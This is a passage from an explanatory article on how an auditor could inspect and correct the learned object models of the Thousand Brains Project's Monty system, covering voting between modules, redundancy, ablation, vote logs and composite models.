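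### Lining up two mugs

The auditor can compare two plots only after lining them up. Suppose module A has its origin at the centre of the mug's base, and module B has its origin at the centre of the rim, ten centimetres higher. The top of the handle is then at a height of 8 centimetres in A's model and −2 in B's. If A's vote placed B's sensor at a height of 8, that position in B's model would be in empty air above the mug.

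Monty's voting avoids this problem by assuming that the modules learned each object together, in one shared reference frame. Modules that learned it separately would need a translation between their frames:

location in B's model = *Q* × (location in A's model) + *t*

*Q* is a rotation and *t* is a shift. In the example, *Q* changes nothing and *t* lowers every height by ten centimetres. Eight modules form 28 pairs, so a complete set for 77 objects would have 2,156 translations. An auditor who lined up every copy with one module's copy would need only seven translations per object, or 539 in total.

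The Thousand Brains Project's page *Use Pose for Voting* confirms that the poses stored in one module are arbitrary relative to those in another. It also says that a better way of representing symmetry would greatly reduce the number of connections the modules have to learn. For example, many rotations line up two copies of a plain bowl equally well, so the modules don't need to learn each one separately. The page says that current votes carry no pose hypotheses, but in Leadholm and colleagues' 2025 account each vote includes a location on the object. Because these descriptions differ, an auditor should check the code of the version under audit.

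In a recorded team meeting, the Thousand Brains Project's *Review of Reference Frame Transforms in Monty* (2025), Niels Leadholm presented another way for modules to vote. They would vote on the object's centroid, roughly its central point, instead of on locations across its surface. If each module gave the centroid's position relative to the body, the modules could compare answers without sharing a frame for the object. This might simplify voting, but it would not align the modules' stored points for an auditor. A module that had seen only the handle side of a mug might also place the centroid too close to the handle.

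### Matching names across modules

Voting also depends on every module using the same ID for the same object, and the experimenters supply those IDs during training. Without labels, each module generates its own IDs, so "new_object3" in one module and "new_object7" in another might both refer to the mug. *Generalize Voting to Associative Connections*, from the Thousand Brains Project, proposes that modules learn which IDs tend to occur together. It notes that the brain faces the same problem, since a sparse code in one column has to be associated with different codes in other columns.

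For analysis, Monty keeps separate lists that map each module's IDs to real objects. It can fill in these lists during an experiment because the experimenters know which object they are showing. A robot that had learned on its own in somebody's kitchen would have no such lists, so the auditor would have to work out which object each ID refers to.

An auditor can match IDs across modules by counting which ones occur together. Suppose that in 100 runs, module A reports "new_object3" 20 times. Module B reports "new_object7" in 18 of those 20 runs and in only one of the other 80. The two IDs probably stand for the same thing. The auditor should collect these counts with voting switched off, because modules that influence one another will agree more often than their models justify.

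Models in different modules may not match one to one. Module A might have built two models of the same mug on different days, while module B merged the mug with a similar cup. Counts can also be misleading when two objects usually appear together, like a cup and its saucer.

The Thousand Brains Project hopes that the same kind of learning will eventually connect the sight of a cow with the sound of its "moo", and later with words. An auditor could not match those models by comparing plots, because a sound and a cow's body have no shape in common. The auditor would need a record of what occurred together to see that the models represent the same animal.

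### Searching a sample of columns

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a very large system has learned a particular fact, such as where a household keeps its medicines, and can inspect only some of its columns. If a share *s* of the columns holds the fact and the auditor picks *n* columns at random,

chance of missing it = (1 − *s*)^*n*

If 1% of the columns hold the fact, a sample of 100 misses it 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A sample of 300 misses it about 5% of the time. This is encouraging, because 300 columns is only one in 500 for a system with 150,000. The necessary sample size depends on the share of columns that hold the fact, and hardly at all on the size of the system.

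Knowledge held by fewer columns is much harder to find. If only 15 of the 150,000 columns held the fact, the auditor would need to inspect about 27,000 columns for a 95% chance of finding it. Redundancy therefore helps the search, because each extra copy gives the auditor another chance to find the fact.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes the fact in any column that holds it. This may be reasonable with Monty's plots, but an auditor reading sparse codes might decode a column correctly only half the time. The sample of 300 would then miss the fact about 22% of the time instead of 5%. The sample must also be random across the whole system. An auditor who looked only at visual columns could inspect thousands and never find a fact the system had learned by touch.

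An unsuccessful search also doesn't prove that the system lacks the fact. If none of the 300 columns holds the fact, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all columns do. But 1% of 150,000 is 1,500 columns, so the system could still have hundreds of copies.

### When nine modules agree

Suppose nine modules answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an object has a handle, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least five of the nine are right

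Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(9−*k*), summed over *k* from 5 to 9 ≈ 98%

of the time. If all nine make exactly the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and eight of the nine modules add nothing.

Real modules would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose something misleads all nine modules at once in 10% of cases, and each module also makes enough independent errors to lower its accuracy to 80%.

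| How the errors are related | Majority is right | Answer is wrong when all nine agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 98% | Less than 0.001% |
| Half shared, half independent | 90% | 24% |
| Identical | 80% | 20% |

The middle row shows why an auditor should not treat agreement as proof. Adding modules cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90%, because extra votes do not correct a shared error. A unanimous answer is also wrong more often than a single module's answer, because the shared cause always produces unanimity, while nine modules with some independent errors are seldom all right at once. When one or two modules dissent, the majority is almost always right. The example exaggerates by assuming that the shared cause affects every module, but the auditor still needs to know why the modules agree before counting their votes.

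Monty's modules could make the same mistakes for many reasons. They follow the same scoring rules and, in supervised training, receive the same labels. A mug labelled "bowl" in training would be stored as a bowl in every module. Bright blue light would mislead all the colour sensors. It would not affect a touch module that stored no colour, so agreement should be more informative when the modules use different senses. Leadholm and colleagues say that voting across senses should be possible, but they leave it to future work.

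The published results do not show how independent the modules' errors are. In the Thousand Brains Project's benchmarks, five modules needed about a third as many steps as one module and made fewer errors. Leadholm and colleagues also found that systems with more modules needed fewer steps, but their accuracy stayed about the same. That would be expected if the modules shared most of their errors, but it could also be because the larger systems stopped sooner, when each module had gathered less evidence. To find out, the developers could switch voting off, give every module the same number of steps, and publish a table showing how often each pair of modules makes the same mistake.

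### Correcting every copy

If the auditor finds that one model puts the mug's handle in the wrong place, correcting that model may have little effect. Under the Thousand Brains Project's *cortical messaging protocol*, modules never send one another their models, so a correction in one cannot spread to the others. However, the same rule also prevents a corrupted model from spreading.

A few missed copies may be enough to preserve the old behaviour. In Leadholm and colleagues' voting tests, the system stopped once two modules had decided. If the auditor corrected six of eight copies, the other two could still end a run with the old answer. The tutorial requires three of its five modules to decide, and users can raise that number. A higher threshold would give uncorrected copies less influence, but runs would take more steps.

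In Monty, software could do most of the extra work. The tutorial's plotting script already fetches the mug's model from each of the five modules. An auditor could adapt it to move the handle points in all five, if the models were lined up and had matching names. The auditor would then spend most of their effort finding the right translation between frames and checking the result. A wrong match would be dangerous because the script would apply the same mistake everywhere it ran.

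Correcting 1,500 copies of a model would require a very reliable script. If each edit succeeded 99% of the time, about 15 copies would remain unchanged, and the chance of correcting all of them would be less than one in a million. With eight copies, that chance would be about 92%.

Continued learning makes corrections less permanent. If an auditor deleted every module's model of a mug, the system could build new ones the next time it encountered a mug. Edits could also disturb modules higher in the hierarchy, which learn from the output of lower ones. The Thousand Brains Project may limit how fast low-level modules learn so that their representations do not drift too quickly relative to higher ones. An edit could change those representations all at once, so the auditor would need to test the higher modules too.

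### Switching off one part

Researchers often find out what a part of a network does by switching it off and seeing what gets worse, a method called *ablation*. This is unreliable in a system with spare copies, because the rest of the system may keep working without the missing part.

This can happen even when nobody built the copies deliberately. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed single attention layers from a language model while it recalled facts. Later layers changed their contributions and partly compensated for the removal. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training and so might have encouraged this kind of backup.

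Rushing and Nanda followed this up in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They removed individual attention heads, which are smaller than layers, from models of several families and sizes, and tested the models on a broad range of text. Self-repair appeared across the models but was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes the later parts of a model overcorrected. Some of the repair came from a final step that rescales the model's activity, which enlarged the remaining signals when a head was missing.

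An auditor who ignores self-repair will underestimate how much a removed part contributes. Suppose a head adds 10 points to the score of the right answer, and later parts recover 7 of them when the head is removed. The score drops by only 3 points, so the auditor concludes that the head matters little. On a prompt where the later parts recover 11 points, the score rises by 1, and removing the head appears to help.

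Monty could produce the same misleading result without self-repair, because its other modules already have their own models of the mug and would go on using them. Judging by the voting tests, removing one of eight modules would probably slow Monty down without causing many errors. An auditor who removed each module in turn and measured only accuracy could then conclude that none of the eight had learned anything about mugs, which would imply that the system could not recognize a mug.

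The auditor can avoid this mistake by switching off modules in groups. Eight modules can form 255 groups, so testing all of them on 77 objects at five rotations would take about 98,000 runs. That may be feasible in a simulator, but the number of groups roughly doubles with each extra module. A test that needs fewer runs is to delete the model of the mug from every module except one and check whether that module can still recognize the mug. The auditor would have to let a single module end the run, since otherwise the system would wait for modules that no longer have a model of the mug.

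### Using disagreement to find mistakes

Despite these difficulties, redundancy can help an auditor find errors by comparing copies. A single model of a mug with the handle two centimetres too high may look plausible to an auditor who doesn't have the real mug. The error would be obvious if seven other copies had a lower handle. If there were only two copies and they disagreed, the auditor would know only that at least one was wrong, but comparing three or more would usually suggest which one to check.

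Monty's log preserves some of this information because its results file has a separate row for each module in each run. In the tutorial's example, four of the five modules reached a confident, correct decision about the second object. The fifth had the right object in the lead but had not passed its threshold, and it had taken only 8 steps, compared with 20 to 30 for the others. The Thousand Brains Project infers that this module's sensor, which sat higher than the rest, was pointing past the object for much of the run. An auditor who saw only the lower confidence might have blamed the module's model, but the low step count suggests that the sensor was the cause.

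An auditor cannot find an error by comparing copies that all share it. The mislabelled mug would look the same in all eight modules. To catch it, the auditor would need a real mug, the training record or a separately trained system. Redundancy is therefore most useful against faults in single sensors and gaps in single models, and least useful against mistakes in the training data.

An experiment could test whether the cross-check is worth the extra work. The experimenters would train a nine-module Monty on the 77 objects and plant errors in its models, such as moved handles and missing sides. Some errors would affect one copy of an object's model and others all nine. One group of auditors would see a single copy for each object, and if only one copy was faulty, they would see that one. A second group would see the same copies beside the other eight. Neither group would know how many errors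 there were. The experimenters would count each group's false alarms and the errors it found per hour, including the time spent lining up the models.

Both groups would then correct the errors they had found throughout the whole system, and the experimenters would test whether Monty's behaviour changed as intended and stayed the same for other objects. They should repeat the experiment with modules that had learned separately and generated their own IDs, since shared labels and frames would spare the auditors much of the work. If the second group still found more errors per hour and corrected them as reliably, redundancy would help the audit overall. The errors planted in all nine copies would serve as a control, because seeing eight more copies of the same mistake should not make it easier to find.

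## Tracing a group decision from votes to movement

An auditor can compare copies of a model to see what each module has stored, but not why the modules settled on an answer in a given run. Monty has no central unit that counts the votes. In the project's forum thread *Trying to understand voting process*, a user asked why the modules don't send all their votes to one "master" module. Ramy Mounir replied that a master would not help the other modules decide sooner. Each module adds the votes it receives to its own scores and decides for itself, and the run ends once a set number of modules have decided. The reasons for a group decision are therefore spread over several modules, whose scores combine what they sensed with the votes they received.

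### One round of voting

At each step, only the modules that received new input vote, after updating their scores from their own sensors. In the experiments by Leadholm and colleagues, each module sends its votes to every other module, so a system of eight modules has 56 one-way connections.

The sender first rescales its scores so that its lowest becomes −1 and its highest becomes 1:

scaled score = 2 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest) − 1

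The Thousand Brains Project does this so that a module with many observations does not outweigh one with few.

Next, the sender works out where the receiver's sensor would be on the object if the hypothesis were right. It takes the displacement between the two sensors, turns it to line up with the hypothesized object, and adds it to its own hypothesized location:

location in the vote = own location + (object's rotation)⁻¹ × (receiver's sensor − own sensor)

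The sender then passes on only its stronger hypotheses, by default those with a scaled score above 0.8.

For each of its hypotheses, the receiver finds the votes for the same object within a search radius. It averages their scores, giving nearer votes more weight, and adds the result to the hypothesis's evidence. Suppose a vote of 1.0 lands 2 millimetres from a hypothesis and a vote of 0.85 lands 8 millimetres away. If the weights fall linearly from 1 at the hypothesis to 0 at 10 millimetres, they are 0.8 and 0.2, and the hypothesis gains 0.97 points.

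The first version of voting used only the object's name. Viviane Clay writes in the forum thread that this version was very brittle with noise, because the modules could not build up different amounts of evidence for different hypotheses.

### A rim and a handle

All the measurements and scores in this example are invented. Module A's finger rests on the rim of a mug, and module B's on the outer edge of the handle, on the opposite side. The mug is 10 centimetres tall and 8 wide. The handle's outer edge is 7 centimetres to the right of the mug's central axis and 5 above the base, so A's finger is 11 centimetres to the left of B's and 5 higher.

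If the mug is upright, B's vote puts A's finger 4 centimetres left of the axis at a height of 10 centimetres, on the rim. The handle would feel much the same if the mug were upside down, but then the vertical part of the displacement would change sign, and B's vote would put A's finger at height 0, on the edge of the base.

To keep the sums short, voting starts only after each module has made several touches.

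| Hypothesis | A's score | A sends | B's score | B sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, upright | 4.2 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Mug, upside down | 0.8 | nothing | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Bowl | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | nothing |
| Can | 0.4 | nothing | −2.0 | nothing |

Module A has felt only a rim, so it slightly favours the bowl. Module B has felt a handle, so it strongly favours the mug, but it cannot determine which way up the mug is. A's vote for the bowl has no effect on B because the vote places B's finger near the bottom of the bowl, while B's own bowl hypothesis places the finger on the rim.

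At the next step, A's finger moves along the rim, B's moves along the handle, and the modules vote again. To explain the outcome, an auditor would need a log like this one, which keeps sensed and borrowed evidence apart for the hypotheses still in contention:

| Step | Module | Hypothesis | Before | Sensed | Borrowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Mug, upright | 4.2 | – | 1.0 from B | 5.2 |
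| 1 | A | Bowl | 4.4 | – | 0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | B | Mug, upright | 6.0 | – | 0.9 from A | 6.9 |
| 1 | B | Mug, upside down | 5.6 | – | 0 | 5.6 |
| 2 | A | Mug, upright | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 from B | 7.7 |
| 2 | A | Bowl | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | B | Mug, upright | 6.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 from A | 9.4 |
| 2 | B | Mug, upside down | 5.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 7.0 |

With a 20% margin, both modules now decide on an upright mug. Module A, which has never touched the handle, had 5.7 points for the mug and 6.0 for the bowl from its own finger, and the two points from B reversed that order. Module B had 7.5 points of its own for the upright mug and 7.0 for the upside-down one, so it would have been undecided without A's votes.

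Monty adds both kinds of evidence to one running total, so an auditor could not see any of this from the totals alone. For each amount that came from a vote, the log should also record the sender's score before scaling and the distance between the vote and the hypothesis it supported. The message format that Clay and colleagues describe already identifies the sender.

### Auditing messages instead of models

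An auditor could read these messages before the stored models. Suppose a Monty system with eight modules, each storing models of 77 objects, misidentifies a mug as a bowl. The log would show which module first favoured the bowl and which others followed its votes. The auditor could then open the first module's models of the mug and the bowl instead of inspecting all 616 models. The method should also work if a later version stored its objects as sparse codes, because the message format would stay the same.

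A vote leaves out the sensed features and the stored model. Module B could therefore send the same vote for an upright mug because it had touched a handle, because its sensor was faulty, or because somebody had labelled a jug "mug" during training. An auditor can use the messages to find the module responsible, but must then inspect that module to find the cause.

In *Reasoning in CMP message*, forum user firemanc proposed that modules should also send the reasons for their votes, such as which features matched well, how the viewing angle affected the score, and why they rejected other hypotheses. The receiver could then check those reasons and weight the vote accordingly. Niels Leadholm replied that the team does not want modules to share full models or detailed information about how they reached their scores. Modules may not have the same models, especially if they use different senses,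 and a module would need another's full model to interpret its reasons. He also considers such sharing biologically implausible and expects short summaries to take much less computation.

These are good reasons for keeping votes short, but they don't apply to logs. A module could write the reasons for its vote to a file for the auditor without sending them to any other module. With Monty's graphs this would be simple, because the software already calculates the shape and feature scores separately. A module built from simulated neurons might have no separate scores to record.

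Scaling also removes information about the range of the original scores. A module's leading hypothesis gets a 1.0 whether the module's scores run from 0 to 0.5 after one touch or from −50 to 120 after a long exploration. An auditor who read the 1.0 as near-certainty would often be wrong.

At the default threshold, every score that a module sends lies between 0.8 and 1, so votes can strengthen a hypothesis but never weaken one. Module B's evidence against the can does not appear in any message. If B sends no vote for the can, the auditor cannot tell whether B rejected it, had never learned it, or received no input at that step.

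If the modules had made up their own object IDs, the auditor would also have to match these before reading any vote.

### Counting the same touch twice

A module's vote reflects its whole running score, not just the evidence added since its last vote. Modules send their leading hypotheses again at every step, and by default the receiver adds each vote at full weight and keeps all earlier evidence. The same evidence could therefore count more than once. The project's descriptions of voting do not discuss this. The argument below is an inference from the published rules, and nobody appears to have measured the effect in Monty.

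If module A touches the handle, that touch can add at most 2 points to A's score for the mug. If module B touches it instead, B's vote can add a point to A's score at every later step on which B receives new input. After ten such steps, B's votes could have added ten points to A's score, possibly all from one touch. Modules without new input do not vote, which limits the repetition, but even an uninformative new touch lets B send its old conclusion again.

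Evidence can also return to the module it came from. B's vote raises A's score for the mug, which strengthens A's next vote, and that vote raises B's score. As an invented example, suppose both modules score the mug 4.0, the bowl 3.5 and their worst hypothesis −2. Suppose also that each module's votes exactly match the other's hypotheses, and that new touches leave every score unchanged.

| Rounds of voting | Mug | Bowl | Bowl's scaled score |
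|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.33 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.14 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.14 | 0.59 |

For two rounds, the votes raise both objects' scores, but the mug's rises slightly more. The bowl then falls below the threshold, and in the third round only the mug gains. The bowl's score is now under 80% of the mug's, so both modules identify the object as the mug. Voting has turned a small shared preference into a confident joint answer without any new evidence about the object.

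This does not have to happen. If each new touch added a point to both objects, the mug's lead would grow, but neither module would ever reach the 20% margin. Scaling also helps, because it stops a module from passing on an ever larger score. Leadholm and colleagues found that accuracy stayed about level as they added modules, so any double counting did no obvious damage in their tests. But accuracy would not show whether the modules were more confident than their evidence justified.

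One remedy would be to calculate each vote only from evidence the sender sensed itself, which the auditor's log also needs to keep separate. Repeated votes would still count old touches again unless the sender sent only what had changed since its last vote. If every module votes with every other, little evidence would be lost, because each module would still receive evidence directly from every sensor. But a contributor to the forum thread expects that larger systems will have to limit their connections, and in those systems the rule would stop one module from passing on another's evidence. The developers could run Monty with and without the rule and compare how many confident wrong answers each version produces.

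### The voting experiment

Leadholm and colleagues tested voting with a grid of small visual patches, each with its own learning module. The patches moved together like neighbouring parts of a retina, but their sensed locations shifted relative to one another because a patch that crosses a steep curve picks up a point farther away. Monty therefore recalculated the displacements between these locations at every step. The team varied the number of modules but always required two to finish. Systems with more modules needed fewer steps and were about as accurate.

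This does not establish how much of the gain came from voting, because the first two of eight modules would usually finish sooner than both modules out of two even without voting. Suppose each module finishes at a random time, independently of the others and after 30 steps on average, with the same chance of finishing at every moment. Two modules would both be finished after 45 steps on average, and the first two of eight after about eight steps. Real modules that look at neighbouring patches of one object would finish at more similar times, which would make the reduction smaller but not eliminate it.

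Leadholm and colleagues varied the number of modules in their comparison, but not whether the modules voted. Running the same eight modules with voting switched off would separate the effect of voting from the effect of having more modules. It would also help an auditor judge how often a group decision depends on evidence that modules receive from each other, and how often it comes from the two modules with the best views.

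### Choosing where to look next

Monty's decisions also depend on where its sensors go, and it chooses some movements without using an object model. A camera-like sensor moves at random over the visible surface and turns back if it leaves the object, while a finger-like sensor tends to follow strong curves such as a rim. These movements are therefore explained by a random draw or a sensed curve.

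The *hypothesis-testing policy* uses the stored models to find a more informative view. A module takes its two leading objects, turns each as its best hypothesis suggests, and lines them up at the place where it thinks the sensor is. It then chooses the point on the leading object that is farthest from any point on the second:

chosen point = the *i* that maximizes (the smallest distance from *xᵢ* on the leading object to any *xⱼ* on the second)

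If a module's leading hypothesis is a mug and its second is a soup can, it can tell them apart by checking a point on the mug's handle. The module proposes a position from which the sensor would see that point. In the simulator, the sensor jumps there and then resumes its normal movement. A module can use the same method to choose between two rotations of one object. It makes these proposals only after a minimum number of steps and when it has enough evidence for its leading hypothesis.

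An auditor can check such a movement more reliably by repeating the calculation than by guessing. In the earlier example, module A must choose between the mug and a bowl. Suppose the bowl is 16 centimetres wide and 5.5 tall, with a flat bottom 8 centimetres across. When the two models line up at A's finger, the edge of the mug's base directly below the finger is about six centimetres from the nearest part of the bowl, while the outer edge of the handle is only half a centimetre from the bowl's bottom. The policy would therefore send the finger to the edge of the base, although most people would choose the handle.

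Leadholm and colleagues show a real run in which the sensor started on the handle of a spoon. Monty could not yet distinguish the spoon from a fork, so it jumped to a place where its models of the two objects differed, and the evidence quickly shifted toward the spoon.

Over the whole test, the policy made little difference. A finger-like sensor that already followed curves identified 96.4% of objects correctly with the policy and 95.6% without it, and the median number of steps fell from 30 to 28. If the team used its standard 77 objects at five rotations each, the accuracy gap is three runs out of 385. Even if the policy had corrected three runs without causing any new errors, that result would occur by chance one time in eight. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that the change is small and expect deliberate movements to matter more in harder tasks. The policy is already useful to an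 auditor, who can recalculate the reason for some movements from the stored models.

When several modules propose a movement, the motor system carries out the proposal with the highest confidence:

confidence = evidence for the leading hypothesis / number of observations received

Leadholm and colleagues call this a simple heuristic and argue that it makes the movement more likely to be based on a reasonable estimate of the world. But the most confident module may need another observation the least. An auditor should therefore also have the losing proposals, since one of those movements might have exposed a mistake that the chosen one missed.

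Votes can also influence this choice, because they raise a module's evidence without adding to its count of observations. A module's own sensor can contribute at most 2 points per observation, so any confidence above 2 must include evidence from votes, though a lower confidence may include it too.

An auditor could measure the effect of voting in the simulator by replaying a run's recorded movements with voting off. Each module would receive the same observations as before, so most of the difference between the old and new scores would come from other modules' votes. A small part of the difference could have another source, because Monty stops updating hypotheses that fall too far behind, and without votes it might drop different ones. Running Monty again with voting off, but without replaying the movements, would not isolate the effect of voting. The modules might propose different movements,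 and the sensors would then touch different parts of the object.

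## Whether the models stay readable as the system grows

In its published tests, Monty recognizes one object at a time, such as a mug or a spoon. A system that modeled a whole garage or office would have to build large models out of smaller ones. One module would recognize a part and send the result to another module, which would use the part in its model of something bigger. An auditor would have to trace those results from the whole down to the parts.

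### From a car down to its tyres

Monty's designers explain this stacking with a car. One learning module stores a model of a tyre. When it recognizes a tyre, it sends a second module a message in the format that sensors also use:

message = (location, orientation, ID of the recognized object)

The second module treats the ID much as it would a colour. It stores "tyre" as a feature at a location in its own model of a car, and it never receives the points that make up the tyre.

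Stacking could keep a large system readable. If a module stored 100 kinds of car, each as a single piece, it would hold 400 separate sets of tyre points. With stacking, the auditor reads the tyre model once, and the plot of each car shows only a few dozen parts.

Suppose a stacked system mistakes a trailer for a car. The auditor opens the upper module's model of the car and finds that much of the evidence came from "object 17" at two places near the ground. The lower module stores object 17 as a set of points, which look like a tyre when plotted. The auditor has traced the mistake to the trailer's tyres in two steps.

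This works only while object 17 is still the tyre. If somebody retrains the lower module and the tyre becomes object 23, the car's model still refers to 17, which may now be a steering wheel or nothing. The link can also break without retraining. If the lower module fails to recognize a worn tyre and builds a new model for it, the upper module receives an unfamiliar ID from a familiar place on the car. If the lower module learned without labels, the auditor has to identify the part from its plot.

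Tests of learning without labels suggest that such breaks would be common. The Thousand Brains Project's *Benchmark Experiments* page reports runs in which Monty sensed ten objects, one after another, and had to determine whether each was new.

| Ten unlabelled objects | Correctly treated as new on first meeting | Objects per model | Models per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct shapes | 7 of 10 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
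| Distinct shapes, with noise | 7 of 10 | 1.19 | 2.11 |
| Similar shapes | 4 of 10 | 2.60 | 1.30 |

When the objects had similar shapes, the average model mixed points from 2.6 objects, so one of these IDs in a car model might refer to any of several parts. Monty's accuracy score doesn't measure this mixing, because it counts an answer as correct if the object contributed any points to the chosen model. Monty scored 87% on the similar objects after the first round. The Thousand Brains Project points out that a system that merged all ten objects into one model would score 100%.

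Merging may do no harm when the system only has to recognize a car, but an auditor who needs to know which tyre failed could not tell, because the system never stored the difference between the tyres.

### Cross-links between wholes and parts

*The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025; revised August 2026) proposes how the cortex might build such models. Its example is a coffee cup with a logo on its side. A column in one region recognizes the logo and sends the logo's identity, but not its model of the logo, to a column in a higher region that represents the cup. Connections in the other direction carry predictions of which part of the logo the lower column will sense.

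The theory's 2019 version needed only one stored displacement between the cup and the logo. Hawkins and colleagues now think this is too simple, because a logo can bend or grow larger towards one end and people still learn it in a few glances. They propose that the brain links the two objects separately at each location. The invented example below shows a four-centimetre logo that turns upwards halfway along.

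| Place on the cup (across, up) | Place along the logo | Logo's direction on the cup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm, 5 cm | 0 cm | Across |
| 1 cm, 5 cm | 1 cm | Across |
| 2 cm, 5 cm | 2 cm | Turning upwards |
| 2 cm, 6 cm | 3 cm | Up |
| 2 cm, 7 cm | 4 cm | Up |

An auditor can work out the bend from these rows, although no single row contains it. Moving the whole logo down a centimetre would require changing all five rows. A brain-like version would split the information in the rows between the cup's column, which would store the logo's identity, and the connections between the columns, which would store the matching locations.

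The paper also argues that the cortex is a *heterarchy*, a network in which some links run up and down between levels while others run sideways or skip levels. Higher visual regions receive some input directly from the eye (through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain), so they don't have to wait for lower regions to finish. The main areas for vision, touch and hearing are also connected to each other in both directions, so none ranks above the others.

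In this scheme, no object is permanently a whole or a part. A cup can carry a logo that contains a picture of a cup. Two regions are enough to learn many levels of nesting because they can shift their attention. For example, the upper region may first represent a dog and the lower one its head, then the upper region represents the head and the lower one an eye.

That means the brain doesn't need a tall stack of regions, but it gives the auditor more steps to follow. The dog's model refers to the head in the lower region, while the eye is attached to the head in the upper region, so the auditor has to match the two models of the head. Getting from the dog to the pupil of its eye takes three steps down and two such matches. If each of the five is right 95% of the time, the whole sequence is right about 77% of the time. Software that follows the references automatically must also record which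 models it has visited, because a cup with a logo that shows the same cup could otherwise trap it in a loop.

The feedback also makes causes harder to separate. A tyre is evidence for a car, but once a car is the upper module's leading hypothesis, its feedback can make the lower module more likely to recognize a tyre. An auditor tracing why the system recognized a car may therefore find that the two hypotheses supported each other. The upper module also receives direct sensory input, so it may have recognized the car by its overall shape and hardly used the tyre. To tell these cases apart, the auditor would need logs that record the source and time of each piece of evidence.

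The anatomical evidence for cross-links is much stronger than the evidence for this account of their purpose. Hawkins and colleagues cite many studies that support the connections, though they note that findings differ between species and methods. They have no detailed proposal for how the thalamus would calculate the logo's orientation relative to the cup, and they call their account of relative size a best guess. To test the account, they suggest recording from two neighbouring levels of cortex while an animal attends to part of a familiar object. If the account is right, the two levels should represent the part and the whole at the same time.

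In Monty, programmers choose the connections, so an auditor can at least list them, but it is less certain what the auditor would find at each level. The Thousand Brains Project's *Figure out Performance Measures and Supervision in Heterarchy* says that a system learning a dinner table without supervision would probably form a rough model of the knife in the upper module too. An auditor who corrected the detailed model in the lower module might leave the rough one in use.

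### What Monty could do by 2026

The Project has started to test composite objects, and by April 2026 it had implemented a first dataset for them, according to Thousand Brains Project's *Make Dataset to Test Compositional Objects*. The plan was to put logos on common objects such as mugs and bowls, so that Monty could learn the logos and the objects separately before it was shown them together. The developers expect Monty to discover parts without that help only "eventually", for example by learning that a wing is part of a bird without having seen a wing alone.

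Progress on composite models is recent. In the Thousand Brains Project's *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026), from January 2026, the team was still discussing whether to publish a paper on them or spend the time on development. The project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026) then listed improved composite modelling among the first quarter's results, along with a finished research prototype of a two-dimensional sensor module. The August 2026 revision of the heterarchy paper still lists learning composite objects as an idea not yet tested in computational models. The logo tests are therefore a start on the engineering, but they have not yet shown that the theory's location-by-location links work.

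Handwriting shows why the team wants to stack modules. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and the Thousand Brains Project's *Evaluate on Omniglot Dataset* describes Monty's ability to generalize on it as "not great". Monty stores each letter as one rigid piece, but people write the same letter in very different shapes. The developers expect better results when a lower module learns the strokes and a higher one learns their arrangement. This would also help an auditor, who could learn a modest set of strokes and use it to read every letter.

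The Thousand Brains Project still hopes to figure out "behaviors", meaning models that vary over time, according to a participant in its 2025 forum thread *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?*. A plot of a stapler shows where its parts are, but to check whether the system understands stapling, an auditor would need a sequence of plots and the conditions that lead from one to the next.

The largest object set in Monty's published recognition tests is still the 77 household items. The benchmark page also reports results under harder conditions, and those results predate the composite dataset.

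| Test | Correct object |
|---|---|
| 77 objects in the simulator, new rotations and noise | 96.5% |
| 10 similar objects under the same conditions | 91.0% |
| 10 distinct objects, each with distractors nearby | 73.6% |
| 12 scanned objects in the simulator, one view each | 80.0% |
| The same 12 objects in real camera images | 72.9% |
| Real images in dim light | 35.4% |
| Real images with a second object alongside | 43.8% |

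The first two rows use a finger-like sensor, which explains why their accuracy is higher than in the earlier results for a camera-like sensor. Ten lookalikes were harder for Monty to identify than the whole set of 77, taking 162 steps instead of 103. This suggests that audits would get harder as the system grows, because a system that knew thousands of objects would know many lookalikes, and an auditor trying to name unlabelled plots would struggle with the same ones.

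On real images taken in dim light, Monty recognized fewer than half the objects, although its stored models were as readable as before. Monty had learned those models in the simulator from scans, so the failures probably came from differences between the scans and the camera's images. To explain the failures, an auditor would have to examine the sensor's output as well as the stored models.

### Ideas with no shape to plot

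The theory extends reference frames to abstract ideas, and some abstract subjects have natural axes. A timeline has one, and a family tree can be drawn with generations running down the page. In his 2021 book, Hawkins gives the example of historical events, which one person might arrange by date and another on a map. Both would know the same facts but notice different connections between them.

An auditor would have to discover which arrangement such a system used. If the system invented its own axes for contract law, the auditor could plot the points but would not know what it meant for two duties to be close together. Some frames may also need more than three dimensions, and any flat picture of them would distort some distances.

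An auditor could still test the system's predictions. In a model of arithmetic, "add three" could serve as a movement, and the auditor could check that it leads from four to seven. In a model of law, the auditor might change one fact of a case and see whether the system moved to the right conclusion. Such tests could confirm that a frame is useful before anyone could name its axes.

There are no models of abstract concepts to test yet, and the benchmark page lists such concepts only among future capabilities. In the forum discussion *Abstract Concept in Monty*, the developers say they expect Monty to learn links between models of words, physical objects and non-physical ideas, so that the word "cat" calls up both the sound of the word and the look of the animal. Those links might help an auditor, because a plot that nobody could interpret might be connected to a familiar word. They would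 help less with an idea the system had formed without a word for it. In December 2025, viewers at the question session recorded in Thousand Brains Project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025) were still asking how soon Monty would learn language.

### When the models keep changing

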